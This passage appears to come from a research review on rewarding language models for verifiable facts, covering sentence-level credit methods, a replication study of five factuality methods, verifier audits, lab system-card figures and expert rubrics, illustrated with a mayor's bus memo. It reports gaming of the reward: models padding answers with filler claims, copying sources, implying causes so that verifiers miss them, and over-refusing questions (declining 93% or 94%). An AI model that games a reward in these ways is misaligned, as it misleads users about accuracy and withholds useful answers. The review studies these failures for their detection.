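| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% → 19.9% | 1.2 → 1.8 | 7.6% → 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5% → 25.0% | 1.0 → 1.8 | 6.0% → 4.3% |

Three of the four drops in the error rate are statistically significant, but the drop for Qwen3.5-4B could be due to chance. On the same questions, Qwen3.5-9B refused 44% of the time after GRPO with a KL penalty and 94% with the copy penalty.

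The true error rates are probably higher than these, because a sentence counted as an error only when Gemma rated it as almost certainly unsupported by the passages. A smaller verifier, also unused in training, showed a change in the same direction but gave higher error rates. It classified 28.5% of Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences on ExpertQA as unsupported before training and 15.1% afterward. Human checks on another set of questions showed a smaller improvement. People judged 33.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's own sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% afterward.

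The answers as a whole improved less. Two AI judges chose the trained models' answers over the original ones about half the time, with ties counted as half a win. Human annotators preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, and called the rest ties. The other methods did worse, and none beat the original models according to either AI judge.

The low refusal rates have a drawback. According to the judge, the passages contained the answer to only 363 of the 1,183 ExpertQA questions, but the trained Qwen3.5-9B almost never declined to answer. Across the five sets, when the original model had rightly refused and the trained one answered, the judge usually preferred the refusal. An adviser has to be able to tell the mayor when the city's records don't answer a question. Pham and colleagues suggest combining their method with a reward for well-founded refusals.

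They also removed parts of the method one at a time on Qwen3.5-9B:

- Without the copying test, the average share of copied words rose from 22% to 33%, above the original model's 28%.
- Without the emptiness test, the error rate on ExpertQA doubled from 3.7% to 7.5%.
- When every sentence got its whole answer's advantage again, the ExpertQA error rate was 5.1%, but copying stayed below the original level, at 25%.

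Comparing individual sentences therefore seems to make them more accurate, but does little by itself to prevent copying. Without the two tests, the sentence-level reward led to more copying than before training. A developer who has time for only one change should probably change the criteria for earning credit.

The copying test detects only matching words, so a model could pass it by changing a few of them. But the trained models wrote fewer close paraphrases than the original models in 17 of the 20 settings, though longer training might change that. Sentence credit would also discourage quoting, which an adviser sometimes needs to do, for instance when the exact wording of a law matters. The researchers accept that it doesn't suit uses where people want quotations.

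### What happens to the recommendation?

"The city should extend the pilot" is a judgement that the mayor asked for, but it doesn't appear in the city's budget and ridership figures, so it would get 0 under authored-sentence credit. Suppose the verifier supported only the memo's sentences on start date and cost, and the other sampled memos had the same mix of credits. Those two sentences would get an advantage of +1.4 and the other four −0.7, so training would discourage the recommendation just as much as the false claim about City B.

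Penalizing the whole sentence would also discourage the adviser from reporting the 18% rise in ridership, which is correct but appears in the same sentence as the unsupported claim that free fares caused it. Scoring the two claims separately would penalize only the causal claim.

This fits the task set by Pham and colleagues, who told models to use only information stated in the passages and told the judge to reject any added detail, "even a plausible one". But an adviser trained this way would learn to avoid drawing its own conclusions. If the passages included a staff report recommending an extension, the model could earn full credit by paraphrasing that recommendation, whether or not it was sound.

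Li and colleagues give each wrong token an advantage of −1 and divide a matching positive total equally among the tokens in supported claims. If the memo had two wrong tokens, "City" and "B", and 40 tokens in supported claims, each of those 40 would get +0.05. All other tokens get 0, so the recommendation is neither reinforced nor discouraged. An answer without errors gets 0 throughout, which removes the incentive to pad it with safe facts. In tests with two models on three sets of questions, this method produced answers more faithful to their sources than every other training method tested.

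*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead lets text outside the factual claims keep the whole answer's advantage. The paper applies this method to a model's written reasoning, but the same rule could apply to a memo. Training would then reward or penalize the memo's recommendation according to the accuracy of the facts around it, so a correct start date could help a bad recommendation get rewarded.

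Their method also allows for unreliable verdicts. The verifier judges each claim twice, the second time without the most relevant evidence. If its score barely changes, it probably wasn't relying on that evidence, and the verdict gets less weight:

claim's advantage = (1 − w) × A + w × v × |A|

Here A is the answer's advantage, v runs from −1 for a contradicted claim to +1 for a supported one, and w is the weight of the verdict. Suppose the memo has an advantage of +1 and the verifier contradicts the claim about City B. With a weight of 0.8, the claim's advantage is −0.6 and training discourages it. With a weight of 0.3, its advantage is +0.4, so training still reinforces the false claim, though less strongly than it reinforces the rest of the memo.

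| Method | False claim about City B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | Follows the whole memo's score | Follows the whole memo's score |
| Pham and colleagues | Discouraged | Discouraged unless a source makes it |
| Li and colleagues | Discouraged | Left alone |
| Xie and colleagues | Discouraged if the verdict seems reliable | Follows the whole memo's score |

For an adviser, leaving the recommendation unscored seems the safest of these rules, and a developer could combine it with the tests for copying and emptiness. But as with strict extraction, the reward would not train the model to improve its recommendations.

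## Testing whether the trained model is more accurate

A model trained on fact checks usually does better on those checks, either because it makes fewer mistakes or because it has only learned to produce claims that its verifier accepts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, from October 2026, is the first independent attempt to distinguish these explanations for five training methods. The researchers rebuilt each method as originally described, trained a copy of the same model with each one, and ran the same tests on the resulting models. They could not fully reproduce the original results of any method, and none made the shared model substantially more accurate.

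### Rebuilding the five methods

Two of the five methods, FLAME and the three-part reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, appeared earlier. FactAlign labels answers and individual sentences as desirable or not and trains the model on those labels. KnowRL and FAITH train the model on short questions with known answers and give some credit for declining to answer.

| Method | What held up | What didn't |
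|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biographies were 2.6 points more accurate than after conventional training | It won only 38% of comparisons of general quality, against about half in the original |
| FactAlign | The released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points | A new training run lost 2.6 points |
| KnowRL | The released model's score on short questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7% | The model declined 93% of the questions |
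| Three-part reward | Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on other questions | The original gains were about 20 points, and the number of supported claims fell |
| FAITH | Precision rose by 0.3 points on average | The original gain was 1.2 points, and the rebuilt model never declined to answer |

KnowRL's score rose because it counted only the questions the model attempted. Before training, the model attempted 449 of 500 questions and got nine right (2.0%). The trained model attempted 35 and got two right (5.7%).

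The reward encourages declining. A right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 1. If the model is right with probability p, an attempt earns 3p − 1 points on average, so declining earns more when p is below two-thirds. In the researchers' own runs, the model learned to decline almost everything unless they used the original paper's settings and first trained it to imitate good examples.

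### One model, five methods

For the shared comparison, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had trained. They used VeriScore to grade its biographies and its answers to Alpaca-Fact, a set of requests that require factual answers. They used GPT-4o to grade its short answers to TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts.

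| Training | Claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | Correct on TruthfulQA | Declined on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 35.1% | 61.8% | 41.6% | 81.2% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 62.1% | 42.4% | 85.1% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 59.8% | 43.5% | 81.3% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 58.2% | 40.3% | 82.2% |
| Three-part reward | 25.4 | 34.2% | 62.4% | 23.1% | 41.4% |
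| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 10.1% | 17.0% | 0.0% |

Only two results beat the untrained model by more than chance would explain, both on biographies after the researchers had removed irrelevant claims. One was FAITH's precision, which was 37.2% compared with the untrained model's 28.3%. But FAITH was trained on very short answers, and its biographies averaged about three words.

The second was the three-part reward's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by 20, capped at 1. The score rose from 0.325 to 0.342, but the gain was no longer statistically significant when the researchers divided by 23 instead of 20.

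The model trained on the three-part reward also got worse at short questions, which a developer who tested only long answers would have missed. On SimpleQA it declined to answer half as often as before, and wrong answers rose from 15% of all questions to 53%. Nearly all of this change appeared in the first stage of training, when the model imitates examples, so the fact-check reward probably didn't cause it.

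### How much the study can rule out

The researchers ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning with the three-part reward, about a tenth of the roughly 3,706 steps in the original training. In their first run, the average reward rose only from 0.704 over the first 80 steps to 0.718 over the last 80. The model had barely learned to earn the reward, so this run can't show whether earning it makes answers better. The researchers accept this and say the result applies to a tenth of the training, not to the method as a whole.

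They also trained small adapters (extra weights added to a frozen model), while Chen, Kulikov and colleagues adjusted the whole model. They ran each method only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary by chance. In the shared comparison, FLAME's factual examples came from an older and larger Llama model, although FLAME's main idea is that a model should learn from its own answers.

The study is therefore good evidence that these gains are hard to achieve with small-scale training, but weak evidence that full-scale training fails to produce them. The released FactAlign model, which its developers trained at full scale, made 19% fewer unsupported claims than its starting model and 6% more supported ones. However, these claims were counted by SAFE, the same kind of checker that chose the model's training examples.

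### Changing the test instead of the model

Changing the test often affected the scores more than training did. The next table shows the results when the researchers scored the same answers differently.

| Change to the test | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Count irrelevant claims as unsupported | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web | The untrained model's precision falls from 35% to 14% |
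| Divide by 29 supported claims instead of 5 when calculating recall | The untrained model's F1 score on biographies falls from 0.44 to 0.33 |
| Leave out answers with no claims instead of scoring them 0 | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10% to 78% |
| Replace GPT-4o with another judge | Up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades change |

The first two rows leave out FAITH, whose answers were too short for these changes to matter much. Among the other methods, training changed precision most for KnowRL, which lost seven points on biographies.

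Filler claims were common even without a reward for detail. In one run with the three-part reward, a model filled its biography of a garden designer with general facts about garden designers and still scored 0.93 on the precision term.

Wikipedia supported only about two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, and using it instead of the web also changed the models' ranking. Against web evidence, the model trained on the three-part reward was slightly less precise than the untrained one. Against Wikipedia, it was more precise, and the difference was statistically significant. The study's overall conclusion about this reward rests on web evidence, and a researcher who had used only Wikipedia could have reported that the reward worked.

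Repeating a test can change its result. When the researchers ran claim extraction twice on the same answers, they got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. They also scored one unchanged model twice on 64 questions. The two scores differed by 1.5 points, with a margin of error wide enough to include the 2.7-point gain they had first measured for FactAlign. They then scored FactAlign and its starting model together on the same 190 questions. The gain was again 2.7 points, but this time it was unlikely to be due to chance.

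### Checking the verifier by hand

Two of the researchers separately labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. For each claim, they read the question, the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results, and they could use only that evidence. Both judged that 24 of the 300 weren't claims. For example, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles from a list and marked them as supported.

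The two gave the same label on web support 78% of the time. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, which means about a third of those rejections were mistakes.

The labellers also counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence didn't settle it, so the wrongly rejected claims had support in the search results and the verifier misjudged it. True claims rejected because no search result covers them are additional errors.

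VeriScore accepted about 43 of every 100 claims in the untrained model's biographies and rejected 57. (The 35% in the earlier table is lower because it averages the precision of each biography, so short ones count as much as long ones.) If the audit's rates apply here, people would confirm 42 of the accepted claims and overturn 20 of the rejections, raising the share of supported claims from 43% to about 62%. This estimate is rough because the audit's sample mixes six models and two kinds of question, contains more irrelevant claims than the answers did, and covers only the claims on which both people agreed, which were probably the easier ones.

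If the verifier rejects true claims equally often for every model, comparisons between models can still be fair. But training may change the kind of claims a model makes. If a model moves from detailed claims to obvious ones, its measured precision could rise because the verifier makes fewer mistakes on obvious claims, even if the model's error rate stays the same.

The relevance filter made similar mistakes. The labellers confirmed 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The drops of 4 to 15 points in precision are therefore an upper limit on the effect of irrelevant claims.

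### A test procedure

A developer who has trained an adviser on fact checks could test it against the original model as follows:

1. Use a verifier that played no part in training, and preferably different evidence too. Most of Mask-DPO's lead over ordinary DPO disappeared under a different grader.
2. Report the number of claims and supported claims per answer beside precision, so that readers can see whether the model has become more accurate or just says less.
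3. Judge whether each supported claim helps to answer the question, and count the relevant ones separately.
4. Report how often the model declines to answer, with separate figures for questions that the evidence can and can't answer. Declining is a mistake in the first case and often the right response in the second.
5. Extract the claims from each answer several times, and compare the two models on the same questions in the same session.
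6. Train the model more than once, since a single run may be lucky.
7. Have people check a random sample of accepted claims and another of rejected claims, for each model.
8. Use questions that people have really asked an adviser, along with the documents they would have supplied.

The hand checks in step 7 can also correct the precision figure. If P is the share of all extracted claims that the verifier accepts, a is the share of accepted claims that people confirm and r is the share of rejections they confirm, then

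corrected precision = P × a + (1 − P) × (1 − r)

This is the calculation behind the 62% above. The samples have to be fairly large, because with 100 rejected claims and a confirmation rate of 65%, the margin of error on r is about nine points either way.

Step 8 would probably change the results most, because none of the study's four test sets contains requests for advice. For the mayor's question, the verifier would need the city's own records, including the passenger survey.

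The next table applies steps 2 to 4 to several versions of the bus memo, with a verifier that makes no mistakes.

| Version of the memo | Claims | Precision | Supported and relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| City B claim corrected | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| City B claim deleted | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| City B claim kept, ten filler claims added | 15 | 93% | 4 |
| Start date only | 1 | 100% | 1 |
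| Declines to answer | 0 | – | 0 |

The corrected memo and the one that contains only the start date have the same precision, and the padded memo has much higher precision than the original. The last column distinguishes the tied memos and shows that padding added nothing. Precision is undefined for the memo that declines to answer, so its effect on the average depends on whether the tester leaves it out or counts it as 0.

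### What the laboratories report

OpenAI has published some figures on errors in single claims, though they are hard to compare. According to Aigazine, which summarises the company's system card for GPT-5.2, an AI grader with web access found that 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong and that 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. (A system card is the safety and testing report that a laboratory publishes with a model.)

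The two rates can move separately, as they seem to have done with GPT-5.5. The Substack newsletter karozieminski reports, from OpenAI's system card, that the model's individual claims were about 23% more likely to be right than GPT-5.4's, while the chance of an error somewhere in the answer fell by only 3%. The newsletter attributes this to GPT-5.5 putting more facts into each answer. Someone who reads a whole memo before making a decision would notice little of the improvement in individual claims.

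OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), the announcement of a faster model for everyday use, reports that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than the previous version on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. These prompts are closer to advice than biographies are. But OpenAI also describes the new answers as more concise and doesn't give the number of claims per answer, so some of the drop could come from the model making fewer claims overall.

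OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on conversations in which people had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI checked whether the new answer contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test uses real conversations, which is a strength, but the way they were selected could favour a new model. OpenAI chose them because earlier models had failed on them, so another model with the same overall error rate might do better because its mistakes fall in other conversations. Neither measure gives the share of claims that were wrong.

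The same card has a useful precaution against padding. On HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowered Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. Shorter answers gain points by the same rule, so a developer who copied the rule would still need to check that the adviser hadn't left out anything important.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a more prominent figure of 4.2% for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark probably measures inaccurate statements about the model's own capabilities rather than about the world. The post lists it under alignment, and elsewhere says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate statements about its own capabilities, which matches the two figures.

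Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Astra's rate also changed around the launch, from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% by the next day. OpenAI attributed changes in its launch figures to fixes and normal variation between test runs. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about the benchmark and left out even the number of test items.

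The available figures for Anthropic's models come mostly from short questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 economically relevant fields.

An AI adviser can be accurate on such tests and still guess too often when it doesn't know the answer. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that the later Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for recalling facts, but 15th on a measure of whether models decline to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

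OpenAI doesn't say in the Astra card's training section whether it rewards models for passing claim checks. The section describes reinforcement learning that teaches models to refine their reasoning and recognise their mistakes, but it doesn't name the rewards. The GPT-5.5 Instant announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI reduced false claims either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI grades its models with a verifier that it also used to train them.

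## How much of an adviser's value lies in checkable facts

Five of the bus memo's nine claims are factual, but that doesn't mean facts supply five-ninths of its value to the mayor. It helps to ask three separate questions:

- What share of an answer's statements can evidence settle?
- What share of its quality do experts attribute to accuracy?
- How much do better facts improve the reader's decision?

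An answer can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a memo of only correct facts about the history of buses would be fully checkable, but it wouldn't help the mayor.

### Counting checkable statements

The share of claims that are factual depends on how the extractor splits the text. Under the strict rule, five of the memo's nine claims are factual (56%), and under the loose rule, nine of 13 are (69%). Adding ten factual filler claims would raise the strict figure to 79%, but neither the filler nor the switch to the loose rule would tell the mayor anything useful.

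The share also varies with the kind of answer, as the earlier figures for Copilot and for long Chinese answers showed.

Counting claims also gives each one equal weight. The mayor probably knows when the pilot began and roughly what it cost, so those two claims add little. A claim about whether free fares caused the rise in ridership matters much more, but it also counts as only one.

### What doctors look for

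Rubrics come closer to measuring what experts value. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to one question, usually with points for each. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, has 5,000 realistic conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points and belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. The score is

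points earned / total of the positive points available

with anything below 0 counted as 0.

In one of their examples, a patient with haemophilia, whose blood doesn't clot properly, is bleeding into a joint and has falling blood pressure. A clinician asks the AI what to do, and the table shows how its answer scored.

| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the clinician to call for help in the first two sentences | +10 | 0 |
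| Fails to direct the clinician to emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives the dose | +8 | 0 |

The answer earns −3 out of a possible 25 points, so it scores 0. Because it lost points only for what it left out, a fact check could find every sentence correct and give it 100%.

Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for Synduct, tested the company's own medical assistant on HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations. It scored 0.73 for accuracy, but 0.62 for context and 0.58 for completeness. These scores show where the assistant was weak, not how many points the doctors gave to each category. HealthBench's accuracy category is also broader than factual precision, because it includes expressing uncertainty when the evidence is unclear.

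In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. They worried that an answer could collect scattered points while missing a key safety check, so they give no credit until it meets 10 criteria. Credit then rises with each further criterion. They chose 10 because doctors who answered 285 of the cases met about that many on average. Eleven leading models met 40% to 52% of the criteria but scored 18% to 33% when the threshold was applied.

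The threshold doesn't fully solve the problem because it doesn't account for which criteria an answer meets. An answer that made 10 minor points would earn credit even if it missed a dangerous drug interaction. The researchers acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious an error is.

The models also met more criteria than the doctors, who met 34%. Perhaps the models gave better advice, but a long checklist may also favour an answer that mentions everything over one that picks out what matters. The comparison is rough because doctors graded the doctors' answers and GPT-5.1 graded the models'.

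What counts as good advice also depends on where the reader lives. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) describes an attempt to apply HealthBench to Japan. Only about 17% of the conversations contained something that didn't fit Japanese medicine, but over 60% of the criteria examined could not be used as written. Of these, 2,855 needed adjusting and 189 did not apply at all. If criteria for medical answers change this much between countries, we can't assume that the weight doctors give to accuracy would hold for advice to a mayor.

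### Research reports and professional advice

The most direct figure comes from *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), for which 38 professionals wrote 80 tasks in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry, of the kind they might give a junior colleague. They also wrote 15 to 60 criteria for each task. Of these criteria, 34.1% were about extracting information, 62.9% about reasoning and 3.0% about style.

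The categories don't separate factual claims from interpretive ones, so the percentages don't show that facts make up a third of a good report. For example, one task asks for a memo about a fund that pays for vaccines. A "reasoning" criterion requires the memo to state that vaccines are among the most cost-effective health investments, which published studies could support. An "extraction" criterion requires it to state that breaking the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating, which is a forecast. The percentages also give every criterion equal weight, although the professionals rated some as far more important than others.

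A memo meets either of these criteria by including a particular point. Factual precision measures whether the points it includes are true, so a memo could have perfect precision and meet none of the experts' criteria. *DRBench Pro* (2026) likewise distinguishes whether evidence supports an answer's claims from whether the answer is missing relevant information.

Omissions were common when Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, tested research assistants from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. These assistants search the web and write long reports. The test had 101 questions and 2,593 criteria, and the best assistant earned 68% of the available points. Between 45% and 50% of the failures came from two categories:

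- **implicit requirements**, which are points that a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as the side effects of a treatment
- **synthesis**, which means connecting information from different sources instead of listing it.

The assistants did much better at retrieving facts that the user had explicitly asked for. The passenger survey is an example of an implicit requirement, since the mayor didn't ask who the new riders were. But implicit requirements were among the most common criteria, so we would expect many failures on them, and most of those failures involved optional points. We can infer from this what these assistants were bad at, but not what matters most to a reader.

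The results differ in law and finance. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Models were relatively good at following instructions and being practical, but worse at being correct, showing how they reached their conclusions and taking the care the field requires. The best score in each field was about 0.5. Accuracy was still a weakness, but the researchers' examples include inaccurate legal and financial judgements, which a search might not settle.

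*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave 100 research tasks to 16 AI systems and scored their reports on both citation accuracy and overall quality. A program measured citation accuracy, the share of cited statements that the linked page supported. To score quality, a model separately compared each report's coverage, depth, readability and instruction following with those of a reference report. A quality score of 50 means the two reports were equally good. The table shows five of the systems, all released by June 2025.

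| System | Report quality | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.5 | 94.0% | 9.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39.4% | 8.4 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most accurate citations of the 16 systems but the lowest report quality. The correlation between citation accuracy and report quality is −0.26, which is too weak to mean much with so few systems. The correlation between the number of supported citations and quality is 0.67, or 0.53 without Gemini's exceptionally high count. Systems with more supported citations tended to write better reports, but those with a higher share of accurate citations did not.

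There are two reasons to be cautious about the quality scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reports and Gemini Deep Research wrote the reference reports, so Gemini's first place may partly reflect a preference for its own style. The judge also didn't check facts when scoring quality, so a well-written falsehood might not have lowered a report's score. The judge agreed with human experts on 71% of pairs of reports, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (68%), but the experts may have missed the same falsehoods.

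Later benchmarks score facts and analysis separately. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), DeepResearch Bench II has 9,430 criteria, divided into information recall, analysis and presentation. *DEER* (2025) uses rubrics for report quality and separate measurements for verifying information, while *LifeSearch* (2026) scores factual accuracy, citations, reasoning and task success separately. Analysis remains the hardest to score. *RubricAtlas* (2026) describes a way to measure which analyses a report has completed, but leaves the validity of the arguments out of the combined score because its general rules for judging them need more testing.

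### What decision-makers want

People who have to make a decision often prefer information to a recommendation. *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?* (Dalal and Bonaccio, 2010) compared sympathy and four kinds of advice: which option to choose, which to avoid, how to make the decision, and information about the options. According to *How to give advice* (Jarrett, 2010), hundreds of students read about imaginary decisions, such as which job to apply for, along with different combinations of advice from a friend, and then said how satisfied they would be.

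The students liked every kind of advice but consistently preferred information about the options. In a second study, other students imagined asking an expert where to open a shop, how to lay off staff or how to invest an inheritance. They also preferred information, though recommendations were popular too, especially for the investment.

This gives some support for focusing on facts, and suggests that the mayor might be happier with a good account of the options than with "The city should extend the pilot". But "information about the options" can include judgements, such as which job has better prospects. The studies also measured how satisfied students expected to be, not whether they would have chosen better, so their results are a form of approval rating, with the weaknesses described at the start.

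US intelligence agencies have set out what they expect from analysts in more detail. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, traces the rules to a law that incorporated findings from the commissions on the 9/11 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction. The rules are now in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.) The directive requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also has nine standards for the analysis itself, which tell analysts to:

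1. describe the quality of their sources
2. explain their uncertainty
3. separate information from assumptions and judgements
4. consider alternative explanations and outcomes
5. address what the findings mean for the reader
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain any change from earlier judgements
8. make accurate judgements
9. use charts and other visuals where they help.

A claim-level fact check could help with parts of this list, for example by confirming that a source contains what the analyst attributes to it, but it would miss most of the rest. Even the accuracy standard is mainly about judgements, and under it analysts should not avoid difficult ones just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A reward for factual precision tends to encourage that avoidance.

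The bus memo would do badly under the directive because it puts the 18% rise and its supposed cause in the same sentence, as if both were equally certain. An analyst would have to separate them, consider other causes and say how likely the explanation was, using a fixed scale on which "likely" means 55–80%.

Still, the directive describes what the agencies want but doesn't show that following it leads to better decisions. It also gives no guidance on recommending policies, since it prohibits analysts from letting their assessments serve a policy.

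### When a better fact changes the decision

A fact's value to a decision depends on what the reader would have done without it. Suppose another year of free buses costs $4 million, and the mayor mainly wants to take cars off the road. The benefit is worth $6 million if most of the new riders used to drive, but only $1 million if most used to walk. The memo doesn't say which, so the mayor assumes they drove and extends the pilot. In fact most of them used to walk, so the city loses $3 million.

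| Change to the memo | Factual precision | Decision | Gain to the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | Extend | – |
| City B claim corrected | 100% | Extend | $0 |
| Ten filler claims added | 93% | Extend | $0 |
| Survey finding added, verifier has the survey | 83% | End the pilot | $3 million |

The correction to City B has no value here because the mayor would have extended the pilot anyway. It could have helped a less certain mayor, who might have phoned City B and learned something useful.

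The best argument for putting facts first is that a single wrong figure can overturn a recommendation. Suppose most of the new riders did use to drive, but the memo listed the cost of another year as $4 million when it was $8 million. The extension would look like a gain of $2 million when it was a loss of $2 million, and careful reasoning from the wrong figure would only make the mistake more convincing. In the shopping experiment described earlier, each buyer needed one particular feature, so one false claim about a television's resolution could spoil the purchase.

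Rubrics tend to understate the harm a single serious error can do because they add up points. In the system used by Sharma and colleagues, an answer loses up to five points for an error that completely invalidates its reasoning. If the positive criteria were worth 75 points, an otherwise perfect answer with such an error would still score at least 93%. A reader who acted on the error could lose all the benefit of the rest of the answer.

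But a well-briefed leader may already have the right figures. The mayor's finance office can supply the cost of the pilot, and the transport department can count passengers. The mayor would gain more from an adviser who could explain what caused the rise, or point out that the new riders were not the people the scheme was meant to attract. Judging by OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2, the most capable models make far fewer factual errors than the small models used in most of these experiments, which leaves less for fact checking to improve.

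I find the case for interpretation stronger for leaders with a competent staff, and the case for facts stronger for people who have nobody to check the figures. But the survey finding complicates both arguments. It is a fact that a verifier with access to the survey could confirm in seconds. The mistake was leaving it out of the memo, and a reward based only on the memo's claims can't penalize that. So facts can be very valuable to a decision even when raising the memo's factual precision does little to improve it.

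Expert ratings can't settle how much factual accuracy improves decisions, because experts may reward the wrong things. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, make this criticism of medical AI, comparing it with medical research before the 1990s, when trials often measured substances in the blood instead of whether patients lived longer. They argue that developers now train and test models on expert opinions and guidelines instead of patients' outcomes after treatment. Among the general medical models they surveyed, only small ones trained on health records, and not on ordinary language, had learned from treatments together with their results. An adviser's factual precision is also an intermediate measure, so a developer would still need to show that raising it leads to better decisions.

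Ravichandran and colleagues cite a trial deployment by OpenAI and the healthcare provider Penda Health in which clinicians who used an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This is encouraging, but the assistant could have helped by supplying facts, interpreting them or reminding clinicians of something they had overlooked.

None of these studies measures how much of the value of policy advice comes from facts, or changes only the accuracy of an adviser's facts to see how people's decisions change. A researcher could do this by randomly giving officials one of four versions of the same memo, with the factual errors corrected, the analysis improved, both, or neither. Using past decisions with known results would let the researcher see which changes led to better choices, as long as the officials didn't already know the results.

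## What fact checks miss in interpretation, selection and recommendation

The memo's four interpretive claims explain a rise in ridership, forecast a budget, weigh a benefit against a cost and recommend a decision. Under a fact-check reward, the extractor may drop such a claim, or the verifier may mark it unsupported, or mark it supported after finding a source that repeats it. The table shows the memo's score for each outcome, applied to one interpretive claim with everything else unchanged, using the three-part reward with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1.

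| Treatment of the claim | Supported claims | All claims | Factual precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 4 | 5 | 80% | 0.783 |
| Marked unsupported | 4 | 6 | 67% | 0.688 |
| Matched to a source that repeats it | 5 | 6 | 83% | 0.832 |

The first two treatments give careful and careless judgements the same score, and the score under the third depends on what other people have published.

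### The cause

A verifier could check much of the evidence relevant to the claim "free fares caused the rise", such as whether ridership was already climbing before the pilot, whether the city opened a new route that year, and whether ridership also rose in similar cities that kept their fares. It can't observe what ridership would have been in the same city without free buses, so the claim still requires judgement even when the records are complete.

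If the extractor drops the causal claim, the model can name any cause without penalty. If the verifier marks the claim unsupported, the model may learn to imply the cause instead: "The pilot began on 1 March 2025. Ridership rose by 18% over the following year." Both sentences pass, but most readers will still conclude that free fares caused the increase.

Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, uses the term "unsupported inference" for messages that encourage a causal, evaluative or predictive conclusion that the evidence doesn't justify, even if their statements are accurate. In one example, a post gives correct poverty figures for the Trump and Biden years and invites readers to credit one president and blame the other. It gives little attention to the pandemic or the temporary relief programmes that affected the figures. Yi collected messages that professional fact-checkers had investigated, and most of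 the misleading ones involved no outright fabrication. Fact-checkers choose what to investigate, though, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is in advice.

The third treatment rewards claims that have been repeated. If the mayor's press office credits free fares and a local newspaper quotes it, the verifier can count the newspaper report as support. Proper studies may not help much either, because they often disagree and verifiers tend to answer "supports" or "refutes" anyway. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested language models on 150 claims that annotators had labelled as having conflicting evidence. The instructions described the "conflicting" verdict in detail and gave three examples. A panel of three models still answered "supports" or "refutes" for 18.7% of the claims, and four newer models, tested one at a time, did so for 21% to 48%.

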